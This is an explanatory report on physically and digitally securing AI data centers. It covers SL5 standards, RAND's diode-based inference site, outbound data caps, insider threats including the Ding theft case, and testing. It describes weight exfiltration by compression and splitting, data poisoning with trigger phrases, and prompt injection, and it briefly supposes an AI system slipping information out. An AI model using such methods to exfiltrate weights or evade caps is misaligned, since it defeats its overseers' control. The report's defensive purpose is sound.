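Two encryptors in a row keep a link's traffic more secret but make the link less reliable, because both have to work. If each is out of service 0.1 percent of the time and they fail independently, the link is down for about 17.5 hours a year, compared with 8.8 for a single encryptor. A second power feed improves reliability because either feed can carry the load alone. The draft leaves open how to provide spares for encryptors that block all traffic when they fail.

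Enclaves at different sites are not allowed to connect to each other directly over a network. Anything too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted drives, which can carry far more than the cap allows. A courier who takes 12 hours to deliver a 1-terabyte model on a pocket-sized drive moves it at an average of 185 megabits a second. Protecting these transfers then depends on keeping the encryption keys away from whoever carries the drive and requiring two people for sensitive steps.

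Thiergart and colleagues admit that training across several sites may be infeasible under these rules. In Epoch AI's hypothetical network of 23 sites, exchanging the changes from one batch would take more than 36 years at 1 megabit a second. For reinforcement learning, Thiergart and colleagues give the speculative example of sites synchronizing once a day by courier. If each training step took 68 seconds, as in the *TensorHub* test, a site would be almost 1,300 updates behind by the end of each day.

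The draft also leaves open whether any long-distance line can withstand a capable state, even with several encryptors, and it does not yet set a figure for the cap. The chips aren't ready either, because Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators rely on the server's main processor to help isolate their memory, whereas the draft calls for the accelerator to control this itself. Such features take years to develop, so buyers have to ask for them long before the chips exist.

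### RAND's one-way data center

In a talk, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) listed as an open question whether inference could continue at all at SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a way to run inference at SL5 for a narrow set of users, at a purpose-built site that runs models trained elsewhere.

The site consists of strictly separated sections, so that an intruder who takes over one doesn't control the rest. Data diodes make some of the paths one-way. A typical diode has a light source at one end of a fiber and a detector at the other, with nothing that could send light back, so no password or software fault can reverse the flow.

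Diodes are awkward to use because ordinary internet connections depend on replies. The receiver normally confirms each piece of data and requests any that went missing. A diode blocks those requests, so the sender has to add enough redundant data for the receiver to repair errors, or send everything more than once.

A diode also can't make a question-answering site fully one-way, because the site needs at least one path in and one path out. An attacker who controls a machine between the two paths could receive instructions through one and send secrets through the other. Separate paths are still useful because each can have its own simple check. The inbound path might accept only text of a certain length, and nobody could use the outbound path to send commands into the site.

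The rules for messages between the sections matter as much as the diodes, and RAND proposes to verify them formally. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a design follows its specification for every possible input, while ordinary testing covers only the inputs someone thought to try. But a proof can't make up for a rule missing from the specification. Large programs are also very hard to verify, which is one reason to give the site as few features as possible.

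Steve Comer of RAND and William Young, a security engineer, described similar choices a few months earlier in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026): fixed software, no networking, restricted physical inputs, very few staff on site, and a service that works intermittently and tolerates delays. They concluded that adding security controls to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside".

RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make such a site unsuitable for most purposes, but recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Emergency response is a surprising choice if the final design is as intermittent as the one in Comer and Young's slides, since an emergency team can't wait long for an answer. The design's stated aims are confidentiality and integrity, so an operator would have to plan for availability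 separately.

| | SL5 draft standard | RAND's secure inference data center |
|---|---|---|
| Main use | Training, research and internal inference | Inference with trained models |
| Boundary | Air gap around a network that can span several sites | Separated sections with data diodes |
| Main protection against theft | Hardware cap on data leaving each enclave | One-way paths and formally verified messages |
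| Software | New code allowed in the enclave after testing and signing | Fixed |
| Admitted drawback | May prevent training across sites | Too restrictive for general use |

RAND says such sites can be built now with proven technologies. It was less optimistic in 2024, when it concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5, but the new design avoids many of the hardest problems by doing much less. The design still has to be worked out in detail and prototyped, and proven parts can fail in combination in ways that none of them did alone.

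A model needs no outbound data link if its user is in the same room. *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* (Srinivasan and Vasu, 2026) describes a terminal that runs a model on the device and receives data through a broadcast or a data diode, with no way to send anything back over a network. Encryption keys still have to reach the terminal through a separate optical channel, and harmful data could arrive with the broadcast. A thief could also steal the copy of the model stored in each terminal. Srinivasan and Vasu have a commercial interest in the design, having filed a provisional patent application on parts of it.

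### How long a thief would need

A cap offers a simple guarantee. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its links, whatever method they used, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out. The time needed to steal a model is therefore:

time = size of the copy in bits ÷ cap in bits per second

A 1-terabyte model, which might have 500 billion weights of 16 bits each, contains 8 trillion bits. The last column of the table shows how much ordinary output the same cap would allow at 32 bits a token, a common size for uncompressed tokens.

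| Cap | Time to send 1 terabyte | Tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | about 31 million |
| 1 megabit a second | about 93 days | about 31,000 |
| 100 kilobits a second | 2.5 years | about 3,100 |

A cap on outgoing data works only if the site's legitimate output is much smaller than the model. Where it isn't, Thiergart and colleagues say the site needs other controls. A service that produces 10,000 tokens a second takes about 289 days to send out as much data as the whole model contains. At 10 million tokens a second, that takes about 7 hours, and a thief who hid the weights in 1 percent of the traffic would need about 29 days.

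The cap therefore suits internal use much better than a busy public service. People read about five tokens a second, so even 100 kilobits a second could supply about 600 researchers with text as fast as they read it.

AI agents are a harder case because they write much faster than people read. Ten thousand agents each producing 50 tokens a second would send out a model's worth of data in less than six days. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping most of this text inside the enclave. The site could remove the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves, combine many results into one, or send out only a general plan for less capable models to carry out. Monitoring data also needs to be reduced before it leaves. If 100,000 chips each reported a 16-bit temperature reading every second, the readings alone would use 1.6 megabits a second.

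The table assumes that the thief wants an exact copy and can use the whole link. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) recommends strict upload limits but warns that thieves can compress the weights. A copy a tenth of the size would pass through a 100-kilobit cap in about 93 days. But a thief who used the whole link would block everyone else's answers, which staff would notice. Using only a tenth of the link would take ten times as long, bringing the theft back to 2.5 years.

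That delay may still be too short against an attacker who can work for years. An operator has to compare its length with how long the model will be worth stealing and how soon staff would probably notice the theft. The delay helps companies more if they replace their models often, unless an old model would still be dangerous.

Defenders can also use compression. Text compresses much better than weights, so the site could shrink its answers and set a lower cap. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* goes further, proposing that a less capable "gateway" model write the answer outside the protected area and get help from the stronger model through a channel that allows very few bits. If ten bits of help were enough, as the title suggests, a link carrying 100 kilobits a second could support 10,000 answers a second, compared with about six if it carried complete answers of 500 tokens each at 32 bits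 a token. Some tasks will need more than ten bits, though, because a weaker model may fail to generate useful questions.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) adds a "one-in-one-out" rule, under which a message may leave an inference server only in reply to a request. This prevents malicious software on the server from starting a transfer by itself. An outside accomplice could still send the requests, so the paper proposes combining the rule with traffic monitoring and customer identity checks. It also reports that Anthropic already limits outbound traffic to protect its models.

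Public services need controls that don't depend on low volume. Anthropic describes one such control, confidential inference, which keeps data encrypted except inside servers verified as trustworthy. This makes it harder for someone who has broken into the surrounding systems to read the weights, but the service must still send users answers they can read.

In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), Sella Nevo, lead author on RAND's 2024 report, said there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and know that attackers couldn't extract its weights. Decades of attempts have shown cryptographers that a secret key can be used 100 million times without being revealed. Nobody has comparable evidence for AI models, and researchers have extracted parts of one OpenAI model just by sending it queries. Nevo's remark is more than a year old, but the two designs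 are consistent with it because both avoid the public internet.

### Secrets small enough to slip through

A cap limits only the number of bits sent, so it protects large secrets much better than small ones. Thiergart warned in her talk that an important advance in training methods can fit in a couple of lines of code. Twenty lines of 50 characters each would pass through a cap of 100 kilobits per second in less than a tenth of a second. An employee could also memorize them.

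Securing such knowledge requires controls on people as well as on data links. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, says that keeping this knowledge from highly capable states could take isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures might need government help and years of preparation. Researchers who can hardly communicate will probably also produce fewer ideas, so a company has to choose which ideas are worth protecting this way.

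Encryption keys and passwords are just as small. A 256-bit key would pass through the same cap in less than three thousandths of a second. A thief who had already copied the drive it protects could then decrypt the copy, even though no weights had passed through the capped link. Keys should therefore stay inside hardware that uses them without releasing them, as the SL5 draft requires for accelerators in the enclaves.

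A cap on the data links doesn't limit signals that malicious software sends through a machine's emissions, so shielding and distance are needed to weaken those signals. An AI system might itself try to slip information out, so the cap should hold without the system's cooperation.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker needs even less link capacity for sabotage than for stealing an idea, and can send all the data in the permitted direction. In data poisoning, the attacker plants examples in the training data so that the finished model behaves in a way its developers didn't intend. For example, the model might work normally until it encounters a certain phrase, and then write faulty code.

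*AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes research that found the number of poisoned samples needed to corrupt a language model during training stayed nearly constant regardless of the training set's size, so a larger set did little to dilute the poison. The article calls such poisoning a low-cost method of sabotage.

Suppose 500 poisoned documents are enough, and reviewers have time to read 10,000 documents chosen at random:

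- **Training set of 1 million documents:** 10,000 × 500 ÷ 1 million = 5 poisoned documents seen, on average
- **Training set of 1 billion documents:** 10,000 × 500 ÷ 1 billion = 0.005, or about a 0.5 percent chance of seeing even one

Reviewing the training set becomes impractical as it grows, but the attacker's work doesn't increase. Limiting how much data comes in wouldn't help either, because the 500 documents, at 4 kilobytes each, total only 2 megabytes. The attacker may not even need to approach the data center, because AI companies collect much of their training text from public websites.

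The finding is about how many samples an attacker needs, and it doesn't show that a few hundred documents could make a model do whatever an attacker wants. The poisoned documents also have to end up in the training set, and their effect has to survive later training. A hidden reaction to a rare phrase is probably much easier to plant than a general loss of ability, which ordinary tests would reveal.

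Thiergart and colleagues propose sending all outside data to a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Automated detectors there would check text, images, audio, video and software, including code written to fool AI systems that review other code. They would apply stricter thresholds to training data and to code that runs the infrastructure. The detectors would hold back anything suspicious, and people would then review all of it or a sample.

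This arrangement depends on the detectors, because a document they miss may never reach a human reviewer. The draft acknowledges that reliable detection is an open research problem and that today's best measures are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. It asks companies to record which version of a detector checked which data, so that they can recheck the data when better detectors appear. If the model has already been trained on poisoned documents by then, deleting them won't remove their effect. The company would have to return to a checkpoint from before that training or try to correct the model with more training.

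Questions and documents that users submit can also carry attacks. They can make a model ignore its instructions, though they don't change its weights. The risk is greater if the model can run code or change files, because a hidden instruction in a document might then affect other systems. Restricting what the model may do is more dependable than trying to recognize every harmful document.

### Stuxnet, and what people carry in

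Stuxnet is the best-known attack on machines without an internet connection. Security researchers discovered it in 2010, after it had infected control computers at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It probably arrived on USB drives, perhaps through the plant's contractors. When the software found a particular arrangement of industrial controllers, it changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings. Outside analysts estimate that it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have created it, though neither has officially admitted this.

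The air gap made the attack harder because Stuxnet's makers couldn't count on sending it commands once it was inside. They had to build the whole plan into the program and learn a great deal about the plant beforehand, which few criminals could do. But the program was only about half a megabyte, and it didn't need to send anything out to do its damage. Neither a cap on outbound data nor a diode that let files in would have stopped it.

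A data center can reduce the same risk with an import station, a computer outside the protected network that reads every incoming drive. The station checks the files, converts them to simple formats where possible, and passes them on through a diode or on a new drive that never leaves the site. Outside drives then never connect to the protected machines. Encryption doesn't replace this check, because it keeps a drive's contents secret but doesn't show that they are safe.

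Signatures help more, but Stuxnet got around those too. Parts of it carried valid signatures made with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies. In the SL5 draft's enclaves, accelerators would accept only firmware (the chip's built-in software) signed by the manufacturer. This blocks most tampering, but someone who stole the manufacturer's key could sign malicious firmware for every chip that accepts that key. If a site had 100,000 identical accelerators, the same stolen key would work on all of them.

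A software update could bring in malicious code from a supplier that attackers have broken into, but a site that refuses updates keeps every flaw its software already has. RAND's fixed software avoids malicious updates, but it is sensible only if the software is simple enough to contain very few flaws. For more complex software, it's better to install each update on a few isolated machines first and keep the old version ready to restore. A trial will catch careless mistakes and crude attacks, but perhaps not a program that stays inactive until it reaches a particular target, as Stuxnet did.

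A site with 100,000 chips also needs about 270 replacements a day if each chip fails about once a year, as in Google's simulation. The SL5 draft has operators test a sample of accelerators before accepting them. Testing 5 percent of each delivery would probably expose a whole batch of altered chips, but a single altered chip would get through 95 percent of the time. Buying chips without revealing where each one will go makes it harder for an attacker to know which one to tamper with.

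Failed equipment also has to leave the data center, and a broken server may contain a working drive with a complete copy of the weights. Staff should keep count of the drives, and remove and destroy them before returning the rest of the equipment to the manufacturer.

### What a commercial site can use

The 300-megawatt commercial site from the earlier example can't adopt either design as a whole, because its customers answer questions from the public. Suppose its busiest model produces 10 million tokens a second, spread evenly over 1,000 groups of accelerators. One cap for the whole building would have to be so high that a thief could take a 1-terabyte model in about 7 hours.

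A separate cap for each group would work better. Each group sends out only 10,000 tokens a second, so a thief who controlled one group would need 289 days to steal the model. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* likewise recommends limits on transfers between a site's internal systems. But if all the groups run the same software, one flaw could let the thief into every group. Each group could then send a different thousandth of the model, and the theft would again take 7 hours. The operator should therefore also watch for small changes that appear in many groups at the same time.

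The servers that store the model files need a much lower cap on data leaving the site, since they have no reason to send anything to the public. The cooling and power controls can have a real air gap, with updates brought in through an import station. For customers who want to train their own models, the operator could offer a separate hall where training data comes in through a staging area and only small results leave over the network. The finished model would leave on an encrypted drive.

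Administrators also need very little outbound data, because commands and status messages are short. A cap of 10 kilobits a second still allows more than 1,000 characters of text a second, but copying 1 terabyte would take about 25 years. The cap would not stop an administrator from typing a command that shuts down every server in the hall.

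## Guarding against insiders and public hostility

Password checks do not stop an administrator whom the operator has authorized, so the operator also has to limit what each trusted person can do alone. Outsiders can do harm too, although most opponents of data centers stay within the law.

### Who can get in

The staff on the payroll are only some of the people who can enter a site or control it from elsewhere.

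| Group | What their access allows | A useful precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Reaching the racks, power and cooling controls | Two people for the riskiest work |
| Builders | Hiding devices in walls and ducts before the site opens | Guards and inspections from the first day of construction |
| Cleaners | Regular visits to many rooms, often when few others are there | Escorts in the sensitive rooms |
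| Equipment vendors | Opening machines and installing parts or software | Escorts, and tests before a machine goes back into use |
| Remote administrators | Commanding many machines at once | Permissions that expire, and a second approval |
| Research staff | Using the weights and learning the training methods | Access only to their own projects |

In the United States, no federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data center, according to the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026). Commercial clouds that host federal AI systems must meet physical security rules meant to deter insiders. At other data centers, the owner decides what precautions to take. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) describes a contractor, Salute, that supplies guards and security technology to some owners from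 the first stages of construction.

Some insiders cause harm out of malice, like the former Cisco engineer who deleted the company's virtual machines. Others take a bribe, or give in to blackmail or a threat to their family. Many do damage by accident, as the staff and contractors in Aurora did when they drained the cooling towers incorrectly. The American Security Project cites industry surveys in which insiders caused five times as many breaches as outsiders. If those surveys count honest mistakes, the figure is a poor measure of how often employees betray their employers.

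Attackers can also deceive an honest employee, which security specialists call social engineering. A caller might pose as an administrator who has lost a password, or a visitor might arrive in a contractor's vest with a plausible work order. Help desk staff can call back on a number already on file, and gate guards can refuse any visit that the site's staff didn't book. These checks only work if employees feel free to use them, so managers should praise a guard who keeps an impatient executive waiting while checking her badge.

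An employee who is being coerced needs someone at the company to confide in, and will keep quiet if reporting the threat is likely to mean losing the job.

### The SL5 draft's rules for people

In their draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues give every position one of five sensitivity levels (SenL-1 to SenL-5), depending on its access to the most advanced models and to critical infrastructure. Under the draft, the company reviews each position at least once a year.

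| Level | Main obligations and checks |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring, periodic criminal record checks |
| SenL-3 | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and with references, notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | Intensive monitoring of work on the most sensitive systems, special rules for custodians of the weights, restrictions after leaving |

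Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", modeled on the long form the US government uses for security clearances. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, and whenever monitoring raises a concern.

Only people at SenL-5 may enter the protected rooms unescorted, and at least two authorized people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including people at SenL-4 and vendors' technicians, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit. Each entrance is a small chamber with interlocking doors and sensors that detect a second person following the first. Visitors must prove their identity in more than one way.

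These rules take staff time. If a tenth of a site's 100,000 chips need replacing each year, a much lower rate than in Google's simulation, the site must make about 27 replacements a day. If each one occupies two SenL-5 people for an hour, the site needs 27 × 2 ÷ 8 ≈ 7 of them working eight-hour shifts every day for this work. Leaving failed chips in place and replacing many in one visit would reduce that number considerably.

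The draft requires dual authorization for the most sensitive commands, so two people must approve each one. Software can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key between them. If the command involves the weights, at least one of the two must be a SenL-5 custodian. The rule makes bribery and blackmail harder because corrupting one employee no longer gives an attacker control.

Requiring two approvers protects a site best if each judges the request independently. An employee who can choose a friend as the second approver may get a signature without any questions. The US government guidance that the draft builds on suggests rotating who approves requests to make collusion harder. It also warns organizations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals in emergencies that need an immediate response.

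That warning matters in a data center, where a dense rack can overheat in less than a minute. One technician should be able to shut down an overheating hall without waiting for a colleague. Shutting down several halls at once, or raising the temperature limits that protect the chips, should take two people. Thiergart and colleagues concentrate on the weights and encryption keys, so an operator who fears sabotage needs to add these commands to the list of those that require two people.

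### An engineer at Google

The best-documented insider case at an AI company concerns Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019. His work on the software that runs Google's AI supercomputers gave him legitimate access to confidential designs.

Google already had many of the usual safeguards. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), these included guards, cameras, badge-controlled doors, two-factor login and a log of file transfers. The security team received an alert if an employee's account logged in from one place while their badge opened a door in another.

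| Date | What happened, according to the indictment |
|---|---|
| May 2022 | Ding begins uploading confidential files to a personal account |
| June 2022 | A Chinese start-up offers him the post of chief technology officer |
| May 2023 | The main series of uploads ends, and by then he has founded his own company in China |
| December 2 | He uploads more files while in China |
| December 4, 6 and 8 | A colleague scans his badge at the office, at his request |
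| December 8 | Questioned by Google, he signs a statement that he has deleted everything |
| December 26 | He resigns |
| December 29 | Google learns that he has presented his company to investors, suspends his access and finds the earlier uploads |

Ding's uploads had gone unnoticed for 19 months. He copied the contents of files into a notes program on his work laptop and turned the notes into PDFs, which helped him avoid immediate detection. The indictment cites more than 1,000 files, while prosecutors at the trial spoke of more than 500, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

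In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts each of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. The stolen material covered Google's chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him of economic espionage, ruling that the evidence was too weak to show that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria as finding only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government."

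The theft convictions stood, and on September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. That is above the guideline range of zero to six months reported in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). He is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

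Google evidently had records of Ding's early uploads, since it found them when it searched his history, but it didn't run that search until three weeks after the December 8 interview. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer during those weeks. An operator that catches an employee moving confidential files should suspend the employee's account the same day and search all of their earlier activity before accepting an explanation.

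A second person who only wants to be helpful can defeat a two-person rule as thoroughly as an accomplice can. Mint describes the colleague with the badge as an intern, and the public record doesn't suggest that the intern knew about the theft.

### Can a company vet its own staff?

More thorough vetting when Ding was hired would probably not have stopped him, because he made his first upload three years after joining and received the job offer a few weeks later. Even the draft's strictest schedule could have missed him, because his main series of uploads lasted less than a year and could have fallen between two screenings 13 months apart. His contract already restricted outside work that conflicted with Google's business, but he didn't disclose his. Rules that require employees to report their own foreign contacts or second jobs also depend on honesty.

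A spy sent by a state is harder still to catch. A private company can check criminal records, call references and interview the applicant, but it can't search intelligence files or ask allied governments for information. Thiergart and colleagues describe their five levels of vetting as the closest a private company can feasibly get to government clearances. They leave open whether any private vetting is enough against the attackers they have in mind. If it isn't, they suggest classified contracts, arrangements for sharing information with the government, or new legal powers.

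In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national program that would cover personnel security as well as hardware, software and buildings. It may be needed soon, because on the current path AI companies are likely to automate AI research before they reach SL5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

Government clearances don't guarantee loyalty. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while he was spying for Moscow. A company facing the most capable states would still be better off with government help in vetting staff, since only intelligence agencies are likely to know about some foreign ties. But it should rely more on limiting what any one person can do, because those limits also work against spies nobody suspects.

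Ordinary background checks are probably adequate for the 300-megawatt commercial site if the operator also has two-person rules for the weights and for controls that cover several halls. The operator also needs to cancel a departing employee's access immediately and change any shared passwords the employee knew.

### What vetting and monitoring cost

Monitoring produces many false alarms because spies are rare. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, of whom two work for a foreign state, and its monitoring flags 80 percent of spies and 5 percent of everyone else:

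- **Spies flagged:** 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 on average
- **Innocent employees flagged:** 1,998 × 0.05 ≈ 100

More than 98 percent of the people the alarm flags would be innocent. An alarm can justify a closer look, but punishing people based on an alarm alone would drive out good staff and catch few spies.

Suspicion may also fall unevenly. Many AI researchers were born abroad and have relatives there, so rules about foreign contacts affect them much more than they affect their colleagues. In April 2025, the judge in Ding's case said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors wouldn't have brought it if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He let the case continue, and both he and the jury found the theft proven. Even when a company's suspicion of one employee is correct, it can lose others who expect to be suspected too.

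Personnel records can help show where to direct attention because, according to the government guidance in the draft, some insider crimes follow months of visible resentment or conflict with colleagues. The guidance also warns that using these records raises serious privacy concerns, and it recommends involving lawyers. If employees think they'll lose their access by asking for help with debt or depression, they'll hide the problems that make them easiest to bribe or blackmail. An employee who complains about safety may also look "disgruntled" in a manager's notes, so someone outside the employee's chain of command should decide whether a complaint is a reason for concern.

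The strictest rules also make hiring harder. Few researchers will accept intrusive interviews, monitored work and having to report every trip if a competitor requires none of these. Restricting employees after they leave is particularly difficult in California, where many AI companies are based, because state law makes most noncompete agreements unenforceable. Reserving SenL-5 for a small group of well-paid custodians would limit the effect on hiring, but it would also show a foreign agency whom to approach.

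### Knowledge in people's heads

Ding took documents. A researcher who remembers how a model was trained doesn't need to take anything.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied how to protect what they call algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better. They report that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing a language model needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a company two years behind on methods would need eight times as much computing to match the leader. That figure probably overstates the value of secrets, since researchers published many of the improvements.

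| | Model weights | Know-how |
|---|---|---|
| Where it is | Files on servers that the owner can list | Code, documents, messages and many people's memories |
| How it leaves | As a very large transfer or a stolen drive | In a conversation, a talk or a glance at a screen |
| Effect of a data cap | Can delay theft for years | Almost none |
| When an employee leaves | The company can end access | The employee still knows it |

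The 2,000 or more pages that Ding took would come to about 6 megabytes as plain text, at 3,000 characters a page. Under a cap of 100 kilobits a second, stealing a 1-terabyte model would take 2.5 years, but sending those pages would take only eight minutes.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways know-how can leak. The experts they consulted rated spying through people and exploiting weaknesses in a company's staffing and procedures as highly feasible for every category of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. Employees also give away more than they intend at conferences and over drinks, even when no spy is involved.

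Their main remedy is compartmentalization, or dividing information so that few people know all of it. If four teams each worked on one part of a new training method, a spy who wanted the whole method would have to recruit someone on every team or a senior person who oversaw them all. This would also make the research harder, because no team could easily see how a change to its own part affected the others.

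The lower levels of protection are cheap. Much of what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend against amateurs and ordinary professional criminals is already good practice in the industry. The next level adds formal rules for classifying information, an insider-threat program and a divided network, which a normal company could manage. Higher levels restrict daily life, more than protecting model weights would, because the restrictions have to cover conversations as well as servers.

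A company can therefore choose different security levels for its weights and its methods. It might protect the weights against states' routine operations but the methods only against professional criminals. The reverse makes less sense, since someone who has the weights can work out some of the methods from them.

The people who run a data center don't need to know how its models were made. If researchers keep their documents and discussions off the site's systems, a corrupt technician can still damage the racks or steal a drive but will learn little about training methods.

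### Opposition and violence

Hostility from outside the company usually starts with ordinary complaints. People near a planned site may object to its noise, its demand for water and power, or the loss of farmland. Others object to AI itself. Opponents speak at hearings, sue, protest and vote. Some American towns and counties have passed moratoria on new data centers while officials study their effects.

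A moratorium can cost a developer a lot of money, but it isn't a security threat. It affects protection only indirectly, by making it harder to build a second site that could take over the work after an attack. Guards who treat every opponent as a potential attacker waste their attention and give peaceful campaigners a new grievance.

A few opponents of data centers have turned to violence. Bloomberg Government reported in April 2026 that someone had shot at the home of an Indianapolis official who had supported a local data center. Fences around a data center don't protect the officials who support it. The company could share any threats it receives with the local police and avoid pressing officials to appear at publicity events. It should not pay for an official's protection, because that could look like a bribe.

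The group that claimed the January 2026 attack on Berlin's power cables cited AI data centers among its reasons, although most of the people who lost heat had no connection to them. Such attackers want others to copy them, so their published claims often include calls for more sabotage. These calls spread easily online, so their number is a poor guide to how many people intend to act. A post saying that data centers should burn may only express anger, but one that gives a target and a date, or shows knowledge of a site that outsiders shouldn't have, warrants an immediate report to the police.

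Nobody seems to have a reliable count of attacks on data centers. The American Security Project says that physical intrusions rarely become public because operators don't have to report them. It also says that protesters and anti-AI groups have used homemade explosives against generators and other outdoor equipment, but it names no site or date. In a survey it cites, 61 percent of professionals called physical security a leading threat to US data centers, up from 40 percent in 2024. Bloomberg Government reports that more than half of respondents to a survey by the data center association AFCOM named people, inside or outside the organization, as the biggest risk to their infrastructure.

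These surveys measure how worried the industry is, but they can't show whether attacks have become more common. News of the strikes in the Gulf could raise the figures even if domestic attacks had not increased. Violence looks rare in the recorded cases compared with lawful opposition, but one successful arson attack can cut the power for days. Operators should prepare for such an attack without treating people who attend public hearings as likely attackers.

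### What openness can do

Some local anger comes from not knowing what a site will use. Estimates for water vary widely. The American Security Project gives about 110 million gallons a year for a medium-sized cooling system and up to 5 million gallons a day for larger facilities, more than 16 times as much over a year. A site with dry cooling uses almost none. If the company publishes no figure, its neighbors may reasonably assume the highest one they have read.

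Openness works best on problems the operator can fix. An operator can publish noise measurements from the property line and agree to a limit, or show how much power the data center will draw and who will pay for the new power lines. Neighbors who know when the monthly generator tests will happen, and have a phone number that someone answers, are less likely to sue. They may also call that number when they see a stranger near the substation.

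But honest figures won't satisfy people who think the site shouldn't exist, and a large figure may strengthen their case. That is a legitimate result of telling them the truth. Openness is even less likely to dissuade someone who has already decided to set fire to a cable.

Companies have security reasons to disclose less about their data centers, but they sometimes use security as an excuse. Developers have often asked local officials to sign confidentiality agreements, which can keep even the company's name from residents until late in the process. These agreements do little to hide a site, since satellite images and permits reveal it anyway, and they make residents wonder what else they haven't been told.

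| Publish | Keep confidential |
|---|---|
| Yearly and peak water use | Locations of valves and pumps, and the controllers that run them |
| Total power demand | Exact routes of power and fiber lines inside the site |
| Noise levels and times of generator tests | Guards' schedules and camera positions |
| The types of hazardous material on site | How much fuel is in each tank on a given day |
| A contact for complaints | Names and home addresses of technicians |

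Fire crews and the utility need some of the confidential details, which the operator can give directly to the people responsible. Whether to publish other details is harder to decide. Hourly power use, for example, would help residents check that a site is keeping its promises during a heat wave, but it could also show when a large training run starts and stops. The operator could give residents most of what they need by publishing monthly totals and letting an independent auditor check the hourly readings.

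## Testing the defenses and recovering when they fail

An inspector can confirm that a data center has generators, locked entrances and a cap on outbound data, but only a test shows whether they work. Before testing, the operator should set targets for recovery time (how long a service may stay down) and recovery point (how much recent work may be lost). A chatbot needs a short recovery time but has little recent work to lose. A training run can stop for a day, but losing a month of it would be very expensive.

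### What each test can prove

| Test | What a pass shows | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting the grid supply, a cooling loop or a fiber route | The backup took over that day, at that load | Long outages, and several failures at once |
| Hiring people to break in | This team failed by the routes it tried | Whether a bigger team would succeed |
| Trying to send dummy weights out | The cap holds on the known links | Hidden signals, stolen drives, small secrets |
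| Switching off one site | Healthy sites can take over its work | Whether they would have room in a regional crisis |
| Rebuilding as if several sites were gone | The backups are readable and staff know what to restore first | How long replacement equipment would take |

A supply-loss drill is most useful if it disconnects the real supply while the chips are busy. The operator can agree on a temperature at which staff will stop the drill, start with one hall at low load, and work up to the whole site. Some drills should include misleading signals. Google's London generators failed to start in October 2026 because two controllers detected voltage on a feed that staff had disconnected. A drill in which the grid supply just disappears would probably have missed that fault.

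A string of successful tests is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. If a machine passes all n tests, a common statistical rule puts the upper limit on its failure rate at about 3 ÷ n, with 95 percent confidence. A generator that has started every month for two years has passed 24 tests, so it could still fail as often as one time in eight. Twenty identical generators with the same record would have 480 successful starts between them, which lowers the limit to one in 160. But that calculation assumes the generators fail independently, and one delivery of bad fuel could stop all 20.

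For an intrusion test, the operator gives specialists written permission to get in by trickery, climbing or hacking. A manager who can call off the test should be reachable throughout, but the guards on duty shouldn't know the date. The testers should look for weak doors and time the guards' response. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues refers to US rules for rooms where secrets are kept, which require guards to respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if the secrets are in locked containers and within 5 if they aren't. A running server can't be locked in a safe, so the 5-minute limit presumably applies to model weights. If an intruder needs three minutes to get from the first sensor to the racks, the intruder may have two minutes alone with the racks even if the guards meet that limit.

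Five testers working for two weeks put in 10 person-weeks. The attacker in the SL5 draft, with the equivalent of 1,000 people, would put in about 10,000 times as much work over two years. A failed test attack is therefore reasonable evidence that the defenses would stop criminals, but very little evidence that they would stop a capable state.

To test for leaks, staff can place a dummy file the size of a real model in the protected area and ask testers to get it out. The testers should have full control of the area's software, because the hardware cap is supposed to hold even then. A cap of 100 kilobits a second lets out at most 45 megabytes an hour, so if more than that gets out, either the cap has failed or the testers have found a way around it. The SL5 draft requires such tests but lets each company decide how often to run them.

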